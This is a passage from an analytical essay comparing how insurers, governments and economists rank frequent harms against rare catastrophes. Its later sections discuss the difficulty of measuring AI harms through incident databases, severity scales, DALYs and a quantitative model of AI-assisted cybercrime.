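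Large reinsurers have so far avoided paying for much of this damage. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* finds that their catastrophe losses have stayed within budget for the past three years, although insured losses worldwide exceeded $100 billion in 2025 for the sixth year running. This may be partly because many thunderstorm losses fall below the level at which reinsurers start to pay. Good luck with hurricanes probably helped too.

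Munich Re's *Lower losses, growing risks* (2026) estimates insured losses of $44 billion in the first half of 2026, below the ten-year average of $50 billion for those months. US thunderstorms caused half of the total. Swiss Re's figure for the same period is $42 billion, the lowest for a first half since 2020, according to Argus Media.

Neither company thinks the risk has fallen. Haegeli, Grollimund and colleagues (2026), in *Natural catastrophes in 2025*, attribute the low total for 2025 to favourable chance variation around a rising trend, which implied $140 billion for that year and implies $148 billion for 2026. Reinsurers have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they sell protection against such losses. It is still plausible, since the number and value of buildings in exposed places keep growing, but one or two years of results can't confirm or refute it.

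### Exclusions and state backstops

Diversification makes rare losses affordable only if they do not happen together. If one cause could trigger all ten of the $2 billion hazards in the earlier example, the insurer would need $20 billion instead of $4 billion, and the cost of covering each hazard would return to $178 million. An insurer in that position can raise its prices, limit what it will pay or exclude the hazard, as some have started to do with AI liability. Governments sometimes then cover the part of the loss that private insurers will not.

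US nuclear law is the oldest large example. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when most people in the debate believed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money for victims would now come from two layers:

- Private insurance pays the first $500 million for each plant site.
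- If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.

A 5% surcharge can raise the combined amount to about $16.3 billion per accident. Reactor owners owe nothing beyond that limit, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. The law now allows new reactors to join the scheme until the end of 2065.

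The $15 billion layer is cheap because owners pay only after an accident, so nobody has to hold the money in advance. Holding $15 billion of capital at 8% would cost $1.2 billion a year, or about $13 million per reactor, many times the premium for the private layer. But victims would wait more than six years for the full amount, because owners pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor. Payment also depends on owners staying solvent after an accident that might close other reactors.

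All US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner cannot claim for contamination on an ordinary policy. The Congressional Research Service says this is because the Price-Anderson Act already covers those claims. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private layer of that coverage, describes its policy in *Insurance* as fitting closely with the standard nuclear exclusion. The exclusion also protects insurers from accumulation, since a single accident could otherwise bring claims on thousands of home, car and business policies in the same area.

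Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims a dependable source of compensation, perhaps sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. Both can be right. The size of the subsidy depends on how often damage would exceed the limit, which can't be estimated from US experience because no accident there has exceeded even the private layer. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, caused public damages of more than $90 billion. The liability limit for a similar accident at a single US site would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

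Terrorism insurance, by contrast, had a private market that collapsed. Insurers and reinsurers withdrew after the attacks of September 2001, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), published by the American Bankers Association. Lenders worried about commercial buildings that nobody would insure. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares the cost of large insured losses. The government and insurers together pay at most $100 billion a year.

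The programme expires in 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373–15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it until 2034, and to raise the smallest loss that can count as a certified act of terrorism from $5 million to $10 million from 2029. The Senate passed its own extension on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the programme for seven years but differ on important thresholds, so the two chambers still had to agree on a final text (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

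Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) reports that Mike Flood, who sponsored the House bill, said the programme had never had a claim. The lack of claims does not show that the guarantee has no expected cost to taxpayers. Even if the chance of a claim were 12% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 years. The expected cost is also hard to estimate, because attackers adapt to security measures.

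A government can carry such a risk more cheaply than an insurer because it can borrow or raise taxes after an attack, so it does not need to persuade investors to leave $100 billion idle in case one happens. The average loss is the same whoever pays it, but the large charge for capital mostly disappears.

### Insured losses and harm to society

The rare loss in the first example cost more than the frequent claims mainly because of that charge for capital, so the example gives little support for ranking rare catastrophes first in public policy. The insurer's reasoning applies to public policy only when a loss is too large for society to absorb. A 1-in-24-year disaster is too large for Madagascar to absorb alone, but other countries can help it. A catastrophe that damaged every large economy at once would leave no outside pool of capital to share the loss.

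Solvency rules have a narrower purpose than public policy. According to the IMF, the Swiss Solvency Test determines how much capital an insurer needs to protect policyholders against its insolvency. If an insurer excludes a hazard, it no longer needs capital for it, although the hazard is as dangerous as before. A liability limit has a similar effect. Reactor owners must pay at most $16.3 billion for one accident, whether the damage is $20 billion or $200 billion.

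Insured losses also depend heavily on who buys insurance. Two earthquakes in Venezuela on 24 June 2026 killed thousands of people and caused losses of about $30 billion, according to Munich Re. US thunderstorms in the first half of the year caused similar losses. Insurers owed $22 billion for the thunderstorms and less than $1 billion for the earthquakes, so the thunderstorms were more than 20 times as large by insured loss.

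Some frequent harms add little to insurers' property losses or to the capital insurers hold against them. Heatwaves are one example, because they seldom damage buildings directly. Munich Re says heatwaves are now thought to kill more people than any other natural hazard, and it cites an estimate of more than 5,000 heat-related deaths in Germany between April and June 2026.

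## Where the seven cases agree and where they differ

As with heatwaves, the rank of most hazards in the seven cases depends on what an analyst counts.

| Case | What analysts count | Period | An event that has not happened | Extra weight for large events | What tends to rank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease | Healthy years lost | One past year | Counts as zero | No | Frequent diseases, except during a catastrophe |
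| Pandemic models | Expected deaths | Average year | Comes from a fitted curve or simulation | No | The largest pandemics |
| UN disaster records | Deaths, homes, money | Past decades | Left out | No | Large disasters by deaths, near tie by money |
| Dutch safety rules | Cost of protection, damage, deaths | Yearly probability | Extrapolated or modelled | Only in the limit for industrial accidents | No ranking across hazards |
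| UK risk register | Impact and likelihood scores | Two or five years | Officials write a scenario and score it | No, and all tolls above 1,000 score the same | Likely, severe emergencies |
| Asteroid surveys | Expected deaths | Average year | Estimated from craters and asteroid counts | No | Asteroids over 1 km, until astronomers found most of them |
| Insurance | Insured losses | One year | Simulated | Yes, through the cost of capital | Rare losses by capital, storms and fires by recent claims |

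### What decides the ranking

Only the Dutch industrial limit and the insurers' capital charges give large events extra weight. The pandemic and asteroid estimates count every death equally, and in both, large, rare events still account for more than 90% of expected deaths. A rare catastrophe can therefore rank first without extra weight, but only if the method includes events missing from the historical record.

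Ranking hazards by recorded harm usually puts frequent ones higher, because most years contain no catastrophe. Large disasters still account for 86% of the deaths in the UN databases, because those databases pool 82 countries over several decades. If each country had a major earthquake once a century, the group would have about four every five years. Pooling countries cannot add events to the record in the same way for a pandemic that reaches all of them at once.

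Rare hazards sometimes, but not always, rank high when compared by modelled average toll. Respiratory pandemics roughly tie with ordinary lower respiratory infections, while the expected toll from asteroids, before any surveys, was about a thousandth as high. A hazard can therefore rank far below a common disease even when its average comes mainly from its largest events.

Probability cut-offs also affect how hazards rank. EU capital rules give extra weight to rare, severe losses only down to a fixed probability, and the British register does not distinguish between hazards that fall below a cut-off. A hazard just above such a cut-off can outrank a much worse one just below it.

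Several systems avoid comparing frequent moderate harms with rare catastrophes by handling them on separate tracks. The UK government scores acute risks but not chronic ones, disaster agencies finance frequent and rare losses differently, and American insurers leave nuclear accidents to a separate scheme. Separate tracks suit emergency planners and stop a rare hazard from losing its whole budget to harms that people see every year. But somebody still has to divide money between the tracks, and the scores or prices used within each track can't settle how much each should get.

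### When nobody knows the odds

Any ranking by expected loss needs a probability for the rare catastrophe. The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about this probability can dominate a cost–benefit analysis, however much data people collect. His argument has four main assumptions:

- As people become poorer, they value an extra unit of consumption more, without limit as consumption approaches zero.
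- Nobody can set a reliable upper limit on the damage, short of the loss of everything.
- People do not know how widely outcomes vary and must estimate this from a finite number of observations.
- Their initial beliefs do not effectively rule out a very wide spread.

Let C be consumption about two centuries from now as a multiple of today's, and let Y = ln C. In Weitzman's main example, an extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), or exp(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. A cost–benefit analysis requires averaging this value over all possible outcomes.

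If Y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average value of extra consumption is finite, because the probability of very bad outcomes falls faster than that value rises. If people have to estimate the spread, Y follows a Student-t distribution, which has a heavier tail. With about ten observations, an outcome three units of spread below the centre is about 5 times as likely as under the normal distribution, and an outcome five units below is about 940 times as likely. Further out, the value rises exponentially while the probability falls only as a power of the distance, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite however many there are. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

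The infinite quantity is how much people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, not expected deaths. Weitzman does not take the infinity literally, and removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption. This minimum depends on λ, which measures how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of total catastrophe. If λ is 100, they would pay about 1% of consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk. Fan and colleagues use a similar figure, 1.6% of income, for the risk of an individual's own death in rich countries.

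When η is 2, Weitzman's formulas imply that people would give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a probability q of total catastrophe. However, nobody knows the right λ for the end of civilisation.

| Value of λ | Share given up to remove a 0.5% risk | Share given up to remove a 0.05% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure for a 0.5% risk as an illustration. A tenfold change in λ matters as much as a tenfold change in the probability, and no climate measurement can determine λ. He concludes that governments should be more cautious about greenhouse gas emissions but admits he does not know how much more.

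He also thinks the problem is less serious for some catastrophes than for others. Records of past collisions and knowledge of asteroid orbits limit the plausible odds of a large impact. For climate change, he used a 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming within about two centuries, and he called his figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He put that chance at roughly 10,000 times the chance of an asteroid impact of a size that occurs once in 100 million years, though his figures imply about 5,000 times.

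### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus distinguishes two ways extreme events can affect a decision. Suppose planners must decide how far to keep buildings from an earthquake fault. Considering only earthquakes up to the 1-in-100-year level, they choose 100 metres. They then repeat the calculation, including rarer earthquakes each time. If the distance eventually settles at, say, 250 metres, the tail matters but planners can still find a best policy. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing to 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, no best policy exists. He calls this strong tail dominance, and the dismal theorem applies only in such cases.

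Nordhaus objects first to the assumption that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable near zero. That assumption implies that the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. This is a good objection to the infinite result, but a weaker one to Weitzman's version with a minimum level of consumption. In that version, with λ at 1,000, people would give up only about one ten-millionth of their consumption to remove a 1-in-10-billion risk. The amount they would give up to remove a 0.5% risk would still depend heavily on λ.

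His second objection is that a heavy tail alone does not make the average infinite. In a simplified model, suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a for small c. The average value of extra consumption is then infinite only if η is at least a. Either a heavier tail (lower a) or greater risk aversion (higher η) can cause this.

To estimate the tail, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the 6,543 overlapping periods. He estimated an exponent of about 4.2 for all large declines and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Using 3 as a representative exponent, he concluded that the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal risk aversion.

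That threshold seems to be too high by one. Nordhaus derived it for the exponent of a probability density but applied it to an exponent estimated from a cumulative curve, for which the threshold equals the exponent. The average would then become infinite at an η of only 3 with his representative figure, and at about 2.4 for the worst declines. Economists commonly put η between 2 and 5, so his data do not rule out an infinite average. The observations at the extreme end of the tail also all come from Liberia, and one country, unlike the whole world, can get outside help.

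Nordhaus's criticism of Weitzman's temperature estimates is more convincing. Weitzman averaged the upper 5% limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. This gives an imprecise study as much influence as a precise one. In Nordhaus's example, with one sample of 10 observations and another of 10,000, averaging the limits gives 0.36, while pooling the data gives a limit of about 0.02.

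He also uses 400,000 years of evidence from Antarctic ice to argue that climate sensitivity is at most about 12°C. But Weitzman had already argued that an upper bound on warming would not limit the damage, because nobody knows how much harm extreme warming would do. Both can be right, because better statistics can make extreme warming look less likely without showing that people could survive it.

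Another objection, which matters for any rare catastrophe, is that Weitzman's theorem does not include any policy, so it cannot show that spending would reduce the danger. Even an infinite expected loss does not justify paying for protection that does not work. Nordhaus notes that if no spacecraft could deflect the very largest asteroids, the possibility of such an impact would not affect how much to spend on deflection.

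Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about practical decisions than about the theorem. Weitzman wants analysts to judge its relevance case by case, and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finds no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies. The pandemic estimates show weak tail dominance, because their averages are finite but depend heavily on the assumed tail.

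### Why catastrophes cannot always be judged one at a time

Weitzman lists about half a dozen other possible disasters on a similar scale, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. A society willing to give up 83% of its consumption to prevent one of them could not do the same for each of the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this problem arises even when everyone knows the odds and costs.

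In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the future date. When η is 2, welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates, so welfare closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
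|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though each project passes a cost–benefit test when judged alone. People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe while the other remained. After paying for the first project, they would give up at most a third of their remaining consumption for the second, which is less than its 35% cost.

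Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule for catastrophes that arrive at random. Let w be the largest share of consumption people would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share it would actually cost. For η above 1, they convert these into a benefit B and a cost K:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of:

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

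They summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". The value of preventing a set of catastrophes is 1 plus the sum of their benefits (B), divided by the product of 1 + K for each, where K measures the cost of prevention. Suppose one catastrophe has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, while two others each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. Preventing only the first gives 1.33, and preventing all three gives 1.37. The best choice is to prevent only the second and third, which gives 1.41. A government that started with the most valuable single project would therefore prevent the first catastrophe, which the best choice leaves out.

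Frequent smaller harms can compete with a large catastrophe in the same way. Suppose η is 4 and society faces many small catastrophes, each worth 1% of consumption to prevent and costing 0.5%. With no larger threat, society should prevent about 34 of them. If a large catastrophe would cost 10% of consumption to prevent, preventing it would have to be worth about 15%, not 10%, to justify the expense. At that threshold, preventing it would leave enough money to prevent only about 13 of the small ones.

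This interaction depends on costs large enough to make society noticeably poorer. An extra $10 billion a year for pandemic preparedness is about 0.01% of world income, and asteroid surveys cost far less. Society can usually judge projects of that size separately, as long as their total cost remains small. Projects may still compete for a fixed budget, but then the choice is limited by the budget and has little to do with the effect Martin and Pindyck describe. Their rule also requires a known frequency for each catastrophe, so it does not solve Weitzman's problem.

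### Acting on the worst case

A decision maker using a *maximin* rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For the two invented hazards from the start, the rule would put hazard B, which might kill a million people, ahead of hazard A, which kills 1,000 every year, even if B's probability were 1 in a trillion.

In a 2020 article on the maximin rule, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it is generally a bad guide for regulators, because it can make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

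- The worst outcome is very bad and reasonably likely.
- It is very unlikely, but so bad that its expected cost justifies preventing it.
- The distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost–benefit analysis would recommend the same action as the rule. Under the other two, the rule can call for more than cost–benefit analysis would, and Sunstein warns against following it when removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

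An official who cannot state a catastrophe's probability may still be able to calculate the lowest one that would justify spending to prevent it. Suppose $10 billion a year would prevent a pandemic that kills 50 million people, with each death valued at $680,000 as in the earlier estimate. The deaths would cost $34 trillion, so the spending would be worthwhile if the yearly probability were above about 1 in 3,400. If it prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 340. Both thresholds are well below Madhav and colleagues' estimate that a pandemic with 68 million deaths happens about once in 100 years, so the official would not need a precise probability. If plausible estimates for a hazard ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the calculation would not settle whether to spend the money.

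Maximin is least useful when the precaution could also cause a catastrophe. Weitzman raises this problem for nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), which could reduce the danger from warming but could also cause rare catastrophes of their own. If the worst outcomes with and without the precaution are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to choose either option. The official then has to judge which catastrophe is more likely, even if the evidence supports only a rough answer.

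## Attempts to measure AI harms on the same scales

Ranking systemic AI harms against AI catastrophes requires an estimate of how much harm AI does in an ordinary year and an estimate of how likely and how large its worst events could be. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have produced either estimate for AI as a whole. Researchers have thousands of news reports of harm and a few early models of misuse that cover particular kinds of attack.

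### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors give each incident a number. The highest number on its home page on 16 November 2026 was 1828.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and mostly automated collection. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026. An "incident" is an event in which AI led to harm, and a "hazard" is one in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how news becomes an entry:

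1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models discard events that involve no AI harm or hazard and label the rest.
3. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. A model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and merges duplicates.

The OECD does not verify the articles and says the monitor probably covers only some of the world's incidents. The monitor can also count an event twice, because articles that appear more than four days later are likely to become a separate entry. The methodology gives the average number of new entries a day as both 10 and 30, or 3,650 and about 11,000 a year.

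The OECD monitor counts every entry once, whatever the size of the harm. In November 2026 it had one entry for the airline Qantas, which planned to cut 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted more AI. Another was for a law professor who recovered his lecture notes after an AI model deleted them. A third described Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data-centre parts, although the lobbying had harmed nobody.

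The cases in the AI Incident Database also depend on what its editors look for. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including 27 about scams, 25 about political influence and only 5 about jobs, pricing and other economic harms. At least 15 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had searched Kosovo's local news for older cases that the foreign press had missed. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

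### Why a count of reports is not a burden

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons a count of reported AI incidents can rise: people report harm more often, they use AI more, or each use is more likely to cause harm. Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in a million does harm, and journalists report 1% of the harmful ones. There are then 1,000 harmful conversations and 10 reports. The next year people have 3 billion conversations, the chatbot is half as likely to do harm, and journalists report 2% of cases. Reports triple to 30, but harmful conversations rise only 50%, to 1,500, and each conversation is safer.

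Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 had passed that for all of 2024. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Wider use of AI, greater press interest and more harm could all have contributed to the rise, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

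News reports also cover sudden, dramatic events more than slow, diffuse ones, so they probably understate systemic harms most. Official reporting will not correct this soon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU rules provide for reporting serious incidents to the authorities but do not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and a narrow set of severe events.

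Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Analysts then estimate harm and exposure separately. They use direct measurements where these exist, and otherwise combine partial sources or ask experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate.

The test case was conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A language model read the entries and estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in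 2025.

The number of entries grew sixfold in a year, and the number of cases grew at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure is a credible estimate of how fast the problem grew. The larger one probably reflects company data that were published for 2025 but not for 2024. Even an exact count of conversations would not measure burden, because it would not show how many people were harmed who would otherwise have been safe.

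Researchers have also tried to rate how serious each incident was. The AI Incident Database describes a severity scale with measurable criteria for physical harm, financial loss and property damage. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to apply such ratings to the database's reports. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers each rated 10 incidents on 10 types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

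Several language models did at least as well when the researchers compared them with the ratings the two experts agreed on after discussion. That makes automated rating practical, but matching two people who often disagree is a low standard. The sample was also very small.

Another limit of severity levels is that they show which of two harms is worse but not by how much, so two level-2 harms do not add up to one at level 4. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) try to work within this limit by adapting the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to data with several kinds of harm. They apply it to the MIT data to help set priorities. This avoids inventing an exchange rate between kinds of harm, but it does not give a figure in deaths, DALYs or dollars that can be compared with the expected loss from a pandemic.

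### Finding a unit for bias, job loss and lost trust

Some researchers do specify how much of one harm equals another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six severity levels, each with ranges for deaths, dollar damages and displaced jobs. The method starts with deaths and converts them into equivalent amounts of the other harms. The economic harms range from a temporary disruption of one industry to the collapse of the global economy.

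A common scale allows an analyst to compare job loss with a mass-casualty attack, but the result depends largely on how the scale converts one into the other. Suppose a scale treated 50,000 lost jobs as equal to 100 deaths, so that each lost job counted as one five-hundredth of a death. Someone who thought one five-thousandth was fairer would give job losses a tenth of that weight, and no data about AI could show which weight was right.

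Nobody seems to have published a total for AI harm in DALYs, although one could in principle be calculated for physical health. Because the Global Burden of Disease study assigns each death to one cause, AI would have to count as a risk factor, like smoking, that accounts for part of the burden of other causes. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* calculates the effect of a health programme as the burden without it minus the burden with it. An estimate for AI would likewise need the burden with AI and the burden without it.

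Estimates of the harm from chatbot health advice lack a measure of how the advice changes users' health. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week, about 2.8% of the world's population, use ChatGPT for health and wellness questions. If following its advice raised these users' losses from heart disease by 1%, the worldwide burden of heart disease would rise by about 0.028%, or roughly 50,000 DALYs a year. A 1% reduction in their losses would save about as many.

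*The risks of AI-generated health advice* cites tests in which chatbots left out emergency precautions after a miscarriage or recommended giving water to infants. These errors are dangerous, but to learn even whether chatbot advice helps or harms people overall, researchers would have to follow what users did and compare them with similar people who asked a search engine, a relative or nobody.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* describes a biased commercial algorithm that affected over 200 million people in the US health system. The algorithm used past spending to measure need. Because the system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm substantially underestimated how many Black patients needed extra help.

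The 200 million figure measures exposure. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many patients missed care because of the algorithm and how much health they lost. If 50,000 patients each lost 0.02 of a healthy year, the total would be 1,000 DALYs. Doctors choosing without the algorithm might also have been biased, so only the harm beyond what they would have caused would count against AI. The DALY total would be the same if 50,000 patients excluded at random had lost the same amount of health, so anyone who thinks discrimination is wrong in itself, beyond the illness it causes, needs a separate measure for that.

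Job losses are easier to count but hard to value. If each of the 850 Qantas workers spent six months without work and lost $5,000 a month, the total loss would be about $25 million. But the outsourcing agreement would move roles to India, where other people would gain income, and some of the cuts might have happened without AI. The loss also depends on how long people are out of work. In a survey described in another entry in the OECD monitor, 19.1% of US workers whom AI had replaced were later asked to return. A lasting loss of work could also damage health, adding DALYs that lost wages don't capture.

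Loss of trust may be the hardest harm to include, because there are no cases to count. Repeated surveys could show whether trust in news or elections was falling, and comparisons between places with more and less AI-generated content might show how much of the fall AI had caused. Analysts could then count some of the consequences. If distrust lowered vaccination rates, for example, they could measure the extra measles cases in DALYs. But there is no DALY value for a weaker democracy, and people disagree about how much weight to give that harm. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk and gives it no score.

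Given these difficulties, systemic harms could be large and still barely appear in the records, like a disease in a country without death registers.

### A model of AI-assisted cyber attacks

For misuse, researchers have begun to build the kind of model that insurers use for hurricanes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. Most of the team worked at or with SaferAI, a research organisation. In each scenario the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

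- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

An attacker has to complete every step of an attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has five steps and attackers who reach a step complete it 60% of the time, about 7.8% of attempts succeed. With 100 groups each making 20 attempts a year and $500,000 of damage per success, expected damage is about $78 million a year.

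Now suppose AI raises the chance of success at each step to 70%, the number of groups to 150, attempts per group to 30 and damage per successful attempt to $600,000. The overall success rate more than doubles, to 16.8%, and expected damage rises nearly sixfold, to about $454 million. As in the pandemic simulations, modest changes in several inputs combine to produce a large change in the result.

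Murray and colleagues first used historical data and advice from specialists to estimate each factor for attackers who gain nothing from AI. They then estimated how the factors would change as AI improved. They measured AI capability with two sets of hacking tasks, one from security competitions and one from real software flaws. The experts judged how much an AI system able to solve a given task would help a criminal.

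Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For each factor and task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again. The scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set would take 50 estimates per expert in each round.

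Because this is slow, the team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five experts and used its answers across the scenarios. Finally, a computer drew values from the ranges thousands of times, using one expert's ranges for all the factors in each draw, and combined the values into a distribution of expected damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the model's expected damage was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Expected damage rose substantially again for a future AI able to solve all the tasks. But the size of the increase depended heavily on who supplied the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the increase in total risk based on human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on simulated experts' estimates.

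The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is less than a thirtieth of the correct value. Most of the scenarios use only simulated experts, so Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their totals may be too low.

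The human estimates also had a heavy tail, with an average above the 75th percentile. A single extreme estimate can have this effect. If eight experts expect $100 million of extra damage a year and a ninth expects $5 billion, the average is about $644 million, more than six times what the other eight expect. Without the ninth expert, the average would be $100 million.

Unlike the tail in the pandemic models, this one describes disagreement about the average year. It does not give the chance that a particular year will be disastrous, so a finance ministry could not use it to estimate a 1-in-200-year loss.

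The results are illustrative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model covers only economic damage, although they note that attacks on infrastructure can kill. They also favoured kinds of attack that were already common, which is sensible for a first model but means that most of the scenarios describe harms that recur every year. The misuse they quantified is therefore more like frequent moderate harm than catastrophic misuse, and the model gives no probability for an attack that kills thousands of people.

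The current cost of cybercrime, the baseline for measuring any harm AI adds, is itself uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 estimates of it. The paper counts money stolen, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security. If cybercrime cost $300 billion a year and AI added 5%, the extra $15 billion would be very hard to detect in totals this uncertain. GovAI notes that the uncertainty also makes it hard for developers to tell when an AI system might exceed the damage limits they have set themselves.

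### Limits expressed as numbers

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, adding safeguards when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. Murray and colleagues object that this approach never measures risk, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. They want regulators to set limits on expected harm, and point out that the nuclear and aviation industries also moved from describing risk to quantifying it.

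Existing AI law only partly adopts the scales used for other hazards. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no yearly probability. Britain's limit for industrial accidents specifies both size and probability, at 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

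If the British limit applied to each AI system separately, and 50 systems each just met it, the combined chance of such an accident would be about 1% a year. So a regulator would have to decide whether to limit each system, each company or the whole industry.

The other problem is that the risk estimates are too uncertain. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a 50-death accident from one system at anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The limit lies inside that range, so the system might be 50 times too dangerous or 20 times safer than required. Under the rule that Mengesha and colleagues use for incident data, no estimate would be given for a range this wide. A numerical limit could still be useful if it made developers publish their reasoning, but it would not yet separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

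The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out the evidence for each kind of risk and describes experts' disagreement about the likelihood of outcomes such as loss of control. This is a fair account of the state of knowledge, but it does not include the probabilities needed to calculate an expected annual loss.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

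Nuclear regulators had a similar problem, because severe reactor accidents are too rare for a count of them to give a reliable estimate of the risk. They estimate it partly from precursors, which are lesser events in which some safety systems failed and the others worked.

Suppose a reactor's core is damaged only if the plant loses outside power, its backup generators fail and its last cooling pump fails. In 1,000 years of combined operation, a group of reactors loses outside power 20 times. The generators fail on one of those occasions, and the pump fails once in 100 tests. The estimated chance of core damage is 20/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, although no core has ever been damaged.

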